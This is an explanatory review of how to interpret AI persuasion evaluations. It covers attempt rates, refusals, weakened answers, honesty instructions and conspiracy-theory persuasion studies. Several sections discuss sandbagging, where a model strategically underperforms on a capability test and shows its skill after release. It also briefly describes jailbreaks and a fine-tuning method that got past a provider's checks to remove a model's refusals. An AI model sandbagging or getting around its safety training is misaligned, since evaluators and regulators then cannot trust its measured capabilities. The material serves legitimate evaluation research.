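# Trained reluctance and strategic sandbagging in measurements of AI persuasion

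## Why a low persuasion score can have more than one cause

A persuasion evaluation tests how far an AI model can change what people believe or do. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and regulators have begun to expect them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that makers of the most capable models commit to assessing, as Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) note in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. A high score is fairly easy to interpret, since the model has shown that it can persuade. A low score is harder to interpret because the model may lack the skill, its safety training may have held it back, it may have deliberately underperformed, or the testers may have set the test up badly.

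This ambiguity came up publicly in 2024, after Google DeepMind published a set of dangerous-capability tests, several of which tested persuasion. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes one of these, Web of Lies, as requiring the model to construct and defend a convincing falsehood. A reader who could not find the answer in the DeepMind paper asked on an online forum whether the persuasion tests had used models with honesty training or "helpfulness-only" models. Someone on the team's side replied that they did not know the exact details, but that to their knowledge getting the model to lie had been no trouble. This makes it less likely that honesty training lowered the scores, but it does not settle the matter, because a model can lie on request and still put little effort into it.

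### How researchers measure persuasion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a more recent Google DeepMind study, shows the usual design. The study tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant first rated a belief from 0 to 100, such as their support for a public policy. About two thirds then chatted with the model for at least five exchanges while it argued for one side. The rest, the control group, flipped through static information cards that also favoured one side. Everyone then rated the belief again.

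In the policy task, American participants could then give up part or all of a $3 bonus to support a civic organisation. The organisation was fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards, so at the time the choice seemed to cost them money.

The test includes a control group because just reading about a subject shifts people's views. If the chatters shift by 12 points on average towards the side the model argued for, and the card readers shift by 7, the model's *persuasive effect* is the difference, 5 points. Persuasive effect is the average change in people's beliefs or actions, in the direction the testers told the model to push, compared with a baseline or control. Akbulut and colleagues express the comparison as an odds ratio, where 1 means that the model did no better than the cards. Many cheaper tests replace the human participants with a second language model, which also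 lets testers use topics too dangerous to try on people.

A persuasion score can mix together effect, ability and willingness. *Ability* is what the model could achieve if it did its best. *Willingness* is whether it tries at all, and testers measure it by the *attempt rate*, the share of conversations in which the model tries to persuade as instructed. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures only attempts. It counts any content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it works. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade a simulated user to join ISIS, but the test did not measure whether its argument would have moved a real person.

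If a refusal moves nobody, and testers record it as zero, the quantities combine simply:

score = attempt rate × average effect when the model tries

A model that tries to persuade in every conversation and moves people by 3 points gets the same score as a model that tries in a quarter of its conversations and moves people by 12 points when it does. Someone who sees only the final score cannot tell them apart, although the second model is four times as persuasive when it tries.

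Trying harder to persuade does not always have more effect, either. Akbulut and colleagues studied *manipulation*, which is persuasion that bypasses or misleads a person's reasoning, for example through deception or induced fear. On policy topics, 30.3% of the model's responses contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal to pursue. Yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two conditions in what the policy participants believed or did afterward.

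### What safety training does to a model

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, usually with the stated aim of making it helpful, honest and harmless. Training for helpfulness teaches it to do what the user asks, and do it well. *Honesty training* teaches it not to assert falsehoods or create false impressions. *Harmlessness training* teaches it to refuse harmful requests or soften its help with them.

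Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty are compatible in most everyday use, but they conflict in a manipulation test. Suppose a tester instructs the model to use invented facts to frighten someone into a purchase. Harmlessness training discourages frightening the person, and honesty training discourages inventing the facts. The model may refuse, or it may appear to comply but write something mild and accurate, which counts as an attempt and persuades hardly anyone.

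Dassanayake and colleagues point out that capability tests assume the model is performing as well as it can, but developers typically suppress manipulative behaviour in later training. One remedy is to test a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to comply with all requests, including harmful ones. Developers can get one by leaving out harmlessness training, or by training a finished model further on examples of compliance to remove its refusals (*anti-refusal training*).

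The forum reader's question in 2024 also raised the possibility that a model with no harmlessness training might still have had honesty training. That could matter a good deal for persuasion, since deception is one of the main techniques under test.

### What counts as sandbagging

In sport and gambling, to sandbag is to hide one's strength early on. The 2024 forum post *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging*, by van der Weij and co-authors, defines sandbagging in AI as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". "Underperformance" means that a system shows significantly less ability than it actually has, which the post takes to be the best result that current techniques can get out of it. (Using prompting, training or tooling to bring out a model's best performance is called *elicitation*.) "Evaluation" restricts the term to tests of what a system can do, rather than what it would do. "Strategic"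 means that someone underperforms in the belief that they will benefit.

A developer can deliberately cause a low persuasion score. In the post's opening example, an imaginary company finds that its model is much better than humans at changing political opinions, fine-tunes it to do badly on the regulator's persuasion benchmark, and releases it to eager political parties. The post calls this developer sandbagging. If the model itself underperforms strategically, that is AI system sandbagging.

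An ordinary trained refusal seems to fall outside the post's definition of sandbagging. The definition excludes accidental underperformance, and the developer trained the model to avoid harm, without aiming for any particular score. None of the post's six examples has a model refusing during a capability test. The closest is an imaginary model that proves very capable at blackmail before it has had any harmlessness training. After its developer trains it to be harmless, it refuses to blackmail anyone in nearly all later tests, but it starts blackmailing people after release. The post does not class this as sandbagging, because the capability test had already found the ability and the refusals came in a test of what the model would do. A developer who knowingly presented the refusing model's score as a measure of its ability would come much closer to sandbagging.

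One commenter on the post asked why persuasion in the first example counts as a capability while blackmail in the other belongs in an alignment test, when in both cases training hid the manipulation until after release. Another pointed out that a model cannot see its developer's intentions, so deliberate and accidental underperformance might look the same inside the model and need the same technical fix. The reply partly conceded this but said that a low score caused by poor prompting should not be called sandbagging.

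The commenter's point matters in practice because much research on detection uses *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to show a problem so that they can test detection methods on them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) allowed models trained to do badly unless a password appears in the prompt. Such a model need not reason about consequences, and the paper calls this approach an imperfect proxy.

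When interpreting a persuasion score from a developer acting in good faith, the main distinction is whether underperformance is a response to the tester's request or to the consequences of the score. *Trained reluctance* is underperformance that safety training produces because of what the tester asks for, regardless of the result's consequences. *Strategic withholding*, or sandbagging in the narrow sense, is underperformance that a model chooses because of what a high score would lead to.

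### Four explanations of one score

Suppose a developer tests a new chatbot before release by instructing it to use fear and false claims to talk people into spending their bonus on a useless supplement. The participants barely change their ratings on the 0 to 100 scale, and they spend no more than the control group.

The chatbot may have tried hard and been bad at persuading. If this explanation, *inability*, is right, the result should carry over to release, and a malicious customer who gets past the chatbot's safeguards gains little because it has no hidden skill. The finding still applies only to the people and topic tested. Kowal and colleagues caution that failure in one instance does not rule out success with other audiences or in other contexts.

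If a chatbot scores low because of trained reluctance, ordinary users who ask for manipulation would get the same refusals and watered-down pitches that the testers got. The score is therefore a decent forecast for them, but a poor one for a user who knows how to remove the reluctance. It may also be a poor guide to how persuasive the chatbot is when the request looks innocent. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same fifteen models. Anthropic's Claude-Fable-5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, but in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests that gave repeatable results. The researchers warn that a low score on a manipulative task does not necessarily mean that a model is unable to manipulate.

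If the chatbot was withholding strategically, the low score is very weak evidence of how it will behave after release. Strategic withholding requires some *evaluation awareness*, meaning that the model recognises that it is being tested, and a belief that a high score would lead to something it would rather avoid, such as further training or restrictions. Researchers can supply both through the prompt. In *Propensities Please* (2026), a note before each question presents it as part of a fictional dangerous-capability evaluation, while the comparison prompts contain only the task. Once the imagined chatbot is in use and believes that nobody is grading it, it may no longer have a reason to hold back. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes this pattern, in which a model feigns inability during an audit and shows dangerous capabilities later, in a less constrained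 setting.

The last explanation is *weak elicitation*, in which the chatbot has the skill and did not hold back, but the testers failed to bring the skill out. A vague prompt can cause this, as can a conversation that ends too soon. Dementaviciute and colleagues found a case in one of their own tests, where a model argues for a wrong answer in a debate. They had capped the length of each message, and when they generated the answers again without the cap, the new ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.21 with the old one, where 1 would mean an identical order. *Model Evals for Dangerous Capabilities* recommends that testers look through transcripts for spurious failures and fix them. If weak elicitation explains the chatbot's score, performance could jump as soon as any user finds a better prompt, without the user having to defeat a safeguard.

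These explanations can overlap. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had less effect on health topics than on finance or public policy. They suggest that the model's safety guardrails on health may have made its conversation less engaging, and participants rated it as more repetitive there. But the control cards were also unusually persuasive in the health task, perhaps because they were written as focus-group reviews, and a more persuasive control shrinks the measured effect of any model. The study does not establish how much each factor contributed.

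### Why the difference matters

Other people can remove trained reluctance by fine-tuning the model if they have access to its weights, the numbers set during training. Without that access, they can try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round safety training. Kowal and colleagues found that jailbreaking can increase models' willingness to attempt persuasion on harmful topics.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's reluctance even when that is not its purpose. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three models to be sycophantic (to flatter and accommodate the user), then gave each one 296 harmful requests with a line of emotional pressure added. The share of requests refused fell by 7.8 percentage points in the smallest model and by 25.3 and 27.7 points in the two larger ones. These were not persuasion tests, so the figures do not carry over directly, but a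 developer who relies on reluctance has to consider who will be able to retrain the model and on what data.

A model that strategically withholds its abilities will stop once it no longer sees a reason to, and guarding its weights or blocking jailbreaks does not prevent this. Dassanayake and colleagues add that the concern is particularly acute for manipulation, because deceiving evaluators about one's abilities is itself a form of manipulation. A model that could do this well would be among the worst candidates for an *inability argument*, the part of a safety case (a developer's structured argument that a deployment is safe enough) which claims that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried.

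## How refusals and weakened answers lower the score

A model with harmlessness training can refuse a request to manipulate someone, or it can comply but write something milder than it could have. Both lower its persuasion score. Testers can count refusals in the transcripts and try to correct for them. A weakened answer is harder to spot because it looks like an ordinary attempt.

The formula in the previous section counted every refusal as zero. A fuller version gives the conversations without an attempt an effect of their own:

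observed effect = a × e1 + (1 − a) × e0

Here *a* is the attempt rate, *e1* is the average persuasive effect in conversations where the model tries to persuade, and *e0* is the average effect in conversations where it does not. Suppose a model tries in 60% of its conversations, with an average effect of 12 points, and refuses in the rest, with no effect. The observed effect is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 0 = 7.2 points.

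Dividing the observed effect by the attempt rate corrects for refusals only if e0 is zero. Here e0 is zero, so the division gives the right answer, 7.2 / 0.6 = 12. But a model that declines to take sides may still discuss the topic and move people a little. If e0 is 2, the observed effect rises to 8 and the division gives 13.3 instead of 12.

The control group can also make e0 negative. Suppose the control group reads one-sided cards, as in the Google DeepMind study, and the cards move people by 7 points while a refusal doesn't move them at all. The refusal then counts as −7, because the testers measure every effect against the cards. The observed effect becomes 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 7 = 4.4, and dividing by 0.6 gives 7.3, well below 12.

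Even when e0 is zero, dividing by the attempt rate gives only the average effect on topics the model was willing to argue. Testers usually want to know how persuasive the model would be if it always tried, and the two figures match only if its willingness is unrelated to how hard a topic is. Suppose half the topics are mild and half are extreme. The model argues all the mild ones, moving people by 12 points, and a fifth of the extreme ones, moving people by 4. Its attempt rate is again 60%, and its observed effect is 6.4 points. Dividing gives 10.7, but the model would have averaged 8 if it had argued every topic. Dividing can also underestimate the effect if a model refuses the requests where people would be easy to frighten or deceive.

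A very low attempt rate makes the corrected score unreliable, because the correction divides the observed effect by that rate, which magnifies the noise. If testers know the observed effect to within 1 point either way, and the model tries to persuade in 5% of conversations, the corrected figure is uncertain by 20 points either way and gives almost no information about what the model could do.

### How often models refuse

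The most detailed figures on attempt rates come from the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which Kowal and colleagues built at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, with several universities. It contains 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories. Two categories, facts and opinions, are harmless. The other four are controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control over AI, and what the researchers call non-controversially harmful topics, such as physical violence, human trafficking and torture.

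The model under test is given a statement and told to persuade a user of it "as if your life depends on it". GPT-4o plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is at most 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. Another instance of GPT-4o classifies each message by whether it contains any attempt to persuade, and GPT-4o-mini checks for outright refusals. Conversations last three rounds, and the main results come from the first round.

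Every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics. On non-controversially harmful topics, such as trafficking and torture, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused almost every request. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in around 30% of cases, and GPT-4o did so on 59 of 100 topics. But when the researchers instead asked GPT-4o to help the user carry out the harmful act, it refused every time. The harm was the same in both versions, so GPT-4o's refusals evidently depended on the form of the request as well as its subject. A model can therefore have a high attempt rate on a persuasion test even if it looks very cautious on ordinary safety tests.

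Some responses were neither attempts nor refusals. On mass murder, GPT-4o made an attempt in 48% of cases, refused in 38%, and answered without arguing for the statement in the other 14%. Alibaba's Qwen3-32b often did the same. In one conversation, it was told to argue for a form of child exploitation and instead argued for studying offenders' tactics to protect children. Kowal and colleagues read such answers as signs of hesitancy or inability rather than of a safeguard detecting the request. A tester who checked only for refusals would count all these conversations as attempts and overestimate a.

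Whether a weak attempt at persuasion counts as an attempt also depends on the judge. Five judge models rated the same set of GPT-4o's conversations on harmful topics, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user. The refusal rate was fixed at 19%, but the judges' attempt rates ranged from 57% to 74%. Dividing an observed effect of 7.2 points by those rates would give a corrected effect of anywhere from 9.7 to 12.6 points. Attempts also became rarer as conversations went on, because the models drifted off the subject or started agreeing with the user. An attempt rate from the first message can therefore overstate how much of a long conversation the model spends trying to persuade.

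To test how firmly the refusals were in place, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using a method that got past its checks on harmful training data. In the five harmful subcategories, the original model refused 9% to 39% of the time. The fine-tuned version refused at most 2% of the time and attempted to persuade 93% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o's refusals were therefore trained reluctance, since a modest amount of further training got it to write the arguments it had declined to write.

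APE does not measure how well those arguments would work, and Kowal and colleagues warn that this kind of fine-tuning can change a model's style and the quality of its answers. If the training examples come from a much weaker model, the fine-tuned model may become willing to argue for anything but much less persuasive, which would raise a and lower e1 in the formula. They say that their own procedure avoids this, and that separate tests with people confirm it.

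Attempt rates can also change quickly between releases. Kowal, Timm and colleagues ran APE on newer models for *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, an update that FAR.AI published in February 2026. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts on the non-controversially harmful topics. They also refused 15–20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control, where refusals had been close to zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without any jailbreak. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 35% on the same topics, though its behavior also changed between versions. After the researchers told Google about their first results, attempts by a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by about 50 percentage points in two of the harmful subcategories.

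The test settings also affected how often models attempted persuasion. When the researchers removed the sentence about a research study and the one about the model's life depending on it, Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate on the harmful topics fell to 75%. The amount of reasoning before answering made a much bigger difference. Gemini 3 attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful topics with reasoning set to low, but on only about 25% with it set to high. If its attempts moved people by 12 points and its other responses moved nobody, a persuasion test would give 10.8 points at the low setting and 3 at the high one, even though the model was equally persuasive whenever it tried. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at either setting, so more reasoning does not reduce attempts in general.

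For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, a persuasion score on these extreme topics would consist almost entirely of e0. The score would be good evidence that the models refuse, but almost no evidence of how persuasive they could be.

### Leaving the refused tasks out

Testers can also drop the refusals and score only the conversations in which the model took part. Liu, Xu and colleagues did this with PersuSafety, an earlier benchmark described in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025). They tested eight models released in 2023 or 2024 on 472 unethical persuasion tasks, including financial scams and spreading misinformation. GPT-4o played the target in conversations of up to 15 turns.

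Human annotators counted a model as refusing only if it named the ethical problem, said clearly that it would not take part, and held to that for the whole conversation. If the model did not refuse a task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the conversation from 0 to 2 on each of 15 unethical strategies, such as deception, guilt-tripping and threats. People who checked these judgements found 92.6% of them accurate.

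Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also one of the models tested, refused most of the tasks, more than any other model. But when it took part, it used unethical strategies heavily. Liu and colleagues conclude that current safety training can teach a model to refuse a bad task without teaching it to behave ethically once it has started one.

The comparison has the selection problem shown in the arithmetic above, because each model's strategy score covers a different set of tasks. The few tasks that Claude accepted may have been unusual, for instance because their harmful purpose was less obvious. It would have been fairer to compare the models only on tasks that all of them accepted. However, a further experiment with ethically neutral goals, which give a model little reason to refuse, makes it less likely that selection explains the whole result. Claude scored 1.29 out of 2 for manipulative emotional appeals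 on these tasks, compared with 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers told the models about the target's emotional weaknesses, the scores rose to 1.77 and 1.07.

Claude also scored highest when the judge rated the models' persuasiveness on unethical tasks, with 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for GPT-4o and 2.66 for Qwen2.5-7B. These ratings warrant some caution because Claude was grading itself and the targets were simulated. But they fit the other results, in which the model most likely to refuse was also among the most manipulative when it complied. A ranking could place such a model near the bottom if it counted refusals as zero, or near the top if it excluded them.

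### Weakened answers

Developers have reasons to want fewer outright refusals. Someone planning fireworks and someone planning an attack may ask the same technical question, and a model that can only comply or refuse will either help the attacker or turn away the fireworks planner. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 to address this problem. The training focuses less on what the user intends and more on whether the model's response would do harm.

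In the first of two training stages, the model learns from examples of three kinds of good response. It answers harmless questions directly. If the content is restricted but not completely forbidden, it gives general guidance without operational detail. If it cannot safely help even in part, it politely declines and suggests alternatives.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earn high rewards. One grader scores helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1. Another scores safety, s, also from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more serious violations of the safety policy. The reward is their product:

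reward = h × s

Suppose a user asks for a sales message that will frighten people into buying a supplement. The scores in this example are invented. A frightening pitch might get 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might get 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A calm, accurate description of the supplement might get 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. With rewards like these, the model learns to write the calm description, which would probably sell fewer supplements than the frightening pitch.

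That last step is an inference, because Yuan and colleagues did not test persuasion. Their roughly 9,000 test prompts covered illicit wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private data. They trained two models that differed only in the type of safety training. On malicious requests, the safe-completion model's safe answers scored over one point higher for helpfulness than the other model's, on a scale from 1 to 4. A hard refusal gets 1 on this scale, and an answer that partly addresses the request or offers concrete alternatives gets 3.

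The training also seems to weaken the answers that break the rules. A grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of the unsafe answers that GPT-5's reasoning model gave to questions about biological risks. The figure was 42.7% for o3, an older model with refusal training. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides their safety training, but the controlled pair showed a shift in the same direction across the wider set of prompts. Yuan and colleagues describe such models as failing "softer". If persuasion works the same way, even the attempts a model makes despite its safety training will be weaker than they might have been.

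The more openly harmful a request is, the more likely a model is to refuse it rather than weaken its answer. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should still decline when a user states a clear intention to do harm, so a request to recruit for a terrorist group should lower *a*. A request for a pushy sales pitch is more likely to get a softened answer, which lowers *e1*.

An attempt counter such as APE does not detect the softened answer, because a calm sales description still counts as an attempt. Kowal and colleagues also tried finer grading. They told models to argue with varying intensity and asked the judge to identify the level. For messages by GPT-4o, the judge was right 86% of the time when it only had to tell an attempt from no attempt, 58% with three levels, and 2% with a hundred levels, which is hardly better than guessing.

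A model that never refuses but gives weakened answers can therefore score the same 7.2 points as the model at the start of this section. Its attempt rate is 1, so dividing by that rate leaves the score unchanged. To detect the weakening, testers need stronger answers for comparison, either from a differently trained version of the model or from the same model under different instructions.

### Manipulative cues and persuasive effect

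In Google DeepMind's study, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro under different instructions. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of country and topic (public policy, finance or health). In the explicit steering condition, they gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In the non-explicit steering condition, they gave it the hidden goal without telling it to use those techniques, and instructed it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

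The requests were milder than APE's. In the finance task, the model argued for a cautious or a risky investment fund, and in the health task for one of two invented food supplements. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the study, King (2026) notes that the study did not test safeguards on dangerous topics such as terrorism, which the company tests separately. Outright refusals therefore probably had little effect on the results, and any reluctance would have appeared mainly in e1.

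Akbulut and colleagues counted eight manipulative cues, including false promises, false urgency, blaming a group of outsiders, and appeals to fear and guilt. A response can argue hard for one side without using any of these cues, so the cue rates given earlier for the policy conversations, 30.3% with explicit steering and 8.8% without, are not attempt rates. They are also approximate, because the language model that did the counting was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. When the researchers replaced the human participants with simulated ones, the rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%, so figures from simulated conversations may not apply to real ones.

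The study measured belief change in two ways. Participants who started neutral or on the side the model or cards favoured counted as *strengthened* if they moved at least halfway from their starting point to that end of the scale. Participants who started on the other side counted as *flipped* if they crossed the midpoint. The percentages below come from the study's participant counts and odds ratios, and combine all three countries.

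| Topic and outcome | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The researchers also measured two kinds of behaviour on each topic, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus, for a total of twelve outcomes. Explicit and non-explicit steering differed significantly on only three: strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief outcomes in health. Explicit steering had the larger effect on all three.

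Akbulut and colleagues suspect that guardrails made the model less engaging on health, perhaps by keeping it close to the information in its instructions. Under non-explicit steering, participants rated how knowledgeable it was at 2.78 out of 5 on health and 4.32 on policy. In this condition, 50% of participants strengthened their belief, compared with 58% of those who had only read the cards, so the study measured a negative effect for a model that was trying to persuade.

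The unusually persuasive health cards may account for much of the gap between topics. Under explicit steering, the model strengthened the beliefs of 59% of the health participants and 49% of the finance participants, but it looks far more effective in finance because the finance cards had so little effect. The cards cannot explain the gap within health, where 55% of participants flipped under explicit steering and 41% under non-explicit steering, because the researchers compared both groups with the same cards.

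The instruction to manipulate may have partly overridden the model's caution about health. Alternatively, the instruction not to make things up may have limited the model more there, because the supplements did not exist and a model that kept to the facts it was given would soon run out of things to say. The study cannot separate these explanations because it did not include a version of the model without the guardrails.

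On policy, the extra cues brought no significant gain, though the study could have missed a modest one. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group of outsiders or cast doubt on sources such as the media. These are only correlations. The model may, for instance, have appealed to fear and guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

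In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said the model was more inclined to manipulate than earlier ones, but that there was no evidence this made it more effective. Kowal and colleagues object in their February update that the tests were too small to be very reassuring. On one measure, the odds of a participant changing sides had more than doubled on average since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were too wide for the difference to be statistically significant. Kowal and colleagues think Gemini 3 Pro is most likely both more willing to persuade and better at it. That is a fair reading of the averages, but the results are also compatible with little or no improvement.

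A model trained not to use fear and guilt may manipulate less often but change just as many minds, so a low rate of manipulative cues is poor evidence of a low persuasive effect. It is also poor evidence that safety training caused a low persuasion score. If a model persuades hardly anyone and its transcripts contain few cues, testers cannot assume that adding the cues back would have made it more persuasive.

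## How honesty constraints lower the score

Honesty training limits what a model may say while it argues. How much this lowers a persuasion score depends largely on whether the facts favour the side the model has to take. A model told to argue that vaccines are safe loses little by keeping to the truth, but a model told to argue that the moon landings were faked loses much of its material.

Testers can also impose honesty through the prompt, as Google DeepMind did in the condition where it told Gemini 3 Pro not to invent misinformation. An instruction like this is easier to study than honesty training because researchers can add or remove it without changing the model.

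### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In three preregistered studies published in January 2026 (the researchers fixed their analysis plans before collecting data), GPT-4o argued about conspiracy theories with 2,724 American participants. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued either for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. The persuasive effect is the change between the two ratings.

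Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI had fine-tuned to remove its refusals, while Studies 2 and 3 used the standard model. In the first two studies, the prompt allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. The Study 3 prompt included the instruction "you MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments", even when the model was arguing for a conspiracy that had never happened.

| Study | Model | Instruction about honesty | Average rise in belief when the model argued for the theory |
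|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with refusals removed | May lie and invent evidence | 13.7 points |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | May lie and invent evidence | 11.9 points |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o | Must use only accurate arguments | 4.83 points |

Standard GPT-4o seems to have promoted conspiracy theories about as well as a version trained not to refuse, since the 1.8-point gap between Studies 1 and 2 was not statistically significant. But instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect by more than half.

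When GPT-4o argued against the theories, it was about as effective in Study 3 as in the other two studies, so the instruction did not make it a worse persuader in general. Each study had its own participants, and this result also makes it less likely that those in Study 3 happened to be harder to persuade.

### Where the lost points went

The score fell by about 7 points between Study 2 and Study 3, partly because in some conversations the model did not argue for the theory at all. To find these conversations, the researchers applied the judge from APE, the test of persuasion attempts described earlier, to the model's first reply. By this measure, GPT-4o complied in 85.44% of the Study 3 conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory.

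In many of the other conversations, the model began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Participants in the non-compliant conversations finished 14.4 points *less* convinced than they started. In the formula for attempt rates, then, e0 (the effect without an attempt) is −14.4, and the equation for Study 3 is:

4.83 = 0.854 × e1 + 0.146 × (−14.4)

Solving this gives an e1 of about 8.1 points, the average effect when the model did argue for the theory. Dividing 4.83 by the attempt rate, which assumes an e0 of zero, would have given only 5.7.

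If the model had tried to persuade every time, the instruction would have reduced its effect by 3.8 points, from 11.9 to 8.1. The non-attempts account for the remaining 3.3-point drop, to 4.83. The split depends somewhat on the order of the calculation. If the non-attempts are removed first, they account for 3.8 points and weaker persuasion for 3.2. Either way, each factor explains roughly half of the fall, assuming that GPT-4o tried to persuade in nearly all of the Study 2 conversations.

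The estimate is not very precise. The −14.4 comes from about 60 conversations and has a 95% confidence interval from −21.0 to −7.85. Those limits would put e1 anywhere from 7.0 to 9.2, before allowing for error in the 4.83. The judge also looked only at the first reply, so some of what looks like weaker persuasion may be the model changing sides partway through the conversation.

The paper's first version instead described the Study 3 effect in compliant conversations as 67% smaller than with standard GPT-4o and 58% smaller than with the version without refusals. But 8.1 is 68% of 11.9 and 59% of 13.7, so the paper's averages imply that these percentages are the shares of the effect that *remained*. A 67% reduction would have left an effect of 3.9 points in those conversations, and the overall score would have been a little over 1 point instead of 4.83.

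A later version of the paper corrects this. In that version, persuasion in compliant conversations retained 64% of the standard model's effect and 57% of the effect without refusals. It also gives a compliance rate of 85.2%, which changes the estimate of e1 by less than 0.1. A reader of the first version would conclude that a truthful GPT-4o had lost about two thirds of its ability to promote conspiracy theories, rather than about one third.

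Selection could still distort that figure, since the theories that GPT-4o agreed to promote truthfully may be better supported by evidence. The researchers partly addressed this by generating the reply the model would have given if told to argue the opposite side, and keeping only conversations where it would have made an attempt either way. In those conversations, promoting a theory was still 3.09 points less effective than arguing against it. The confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 6.12, so the size of the remaining disadvantage is uncertain.

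### Misleading with true statements

An effect of around 8 points is large for a model that is supposed to tell the truth about mostly false theories. The researchers attribute it to *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a seller can truthfully say that most customers with colds felt better within a week of taking a supplement, but leave out that most people with colds get better within a week anyway.

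*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes three ways a language model can deceive. *Fabrication* is producing false content, *omission* is leaving out relevant true information, and *pragmatic distortion* is saying technically true things that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication. The supplement pitch combines omission and pragmatic distortion. A rule against false statements directly prevents only fabrication.

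The conspiracy studies suggest that fabrication mattered less than one might expect. Even in Study 1, where GPT-4o never refused and was allowed to lie, most of its claims in favour of the theories were accurate. An automated fact-checker scored 26.5% of them below 40 on a scale from 0 (false) to 100 (true), compared with 11.8% of its claims when it argued against the theories.

The researchers also looked at the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory. In Study 1, these raised belief by 10.7 points, compared with 13.7 across all conversations. In Study 2, they raised it by 11.5 points, close to the overall 11.9. Participants chose their own theories, and some theories have more true material to draw on than others, so the comparison does not show that lies have no effect. But if lies had caused most of the increase in Study 2, its most accurate conversations should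 have raised belief noticeably less.

GPT-4o lost 3.8 points in Study 3 even when it complied. If accurate conversations in Study 2 were about as persuasive as the rest, losing the false claims may not explain the whole drop. The instruction may also have led the model to add caveats or concede points to the participant. Part of the loss would then come from the model arguing less forcefully, which can't be measured by counting false claims.

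Some factual material does seem necessary for a large effect. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied the opposite task, in which a model talks people out of conspiracy beliefs. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, belief fell by only 3.81 points, compared with 9.10 points in another condition, in which the model announced that it would try to persuade the participant. Asking the model for short replies roughly halved how much it wrote and removed about a third of its claims, but produced no credible drop in the effect. A model can apparently lose a good deal of its material without becoming much less persuasive, as long as some evidence remains.

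A model whose honesty training fully prevented it from creating false impressions could not palter, which means misleading people with true statements. It would find it very hard to argue one-sidedly for a false theory, so it would have to refuse or present the evidence on both sides. Stricter honesty would therefore lower the score mainly by reducing the attempt rate. Under a narrow rule against false statements, the model would still try to persuade, but with weaker arguments.

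### Persuasion and accuracy on political issues

More persuasive models tend to make more false claims, even though most political questions have true material on both sides and a model can argue either position without inventing anything. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and the researchers compared participants' views afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly with a language model that could search the web, and rated 81% of them accurate.

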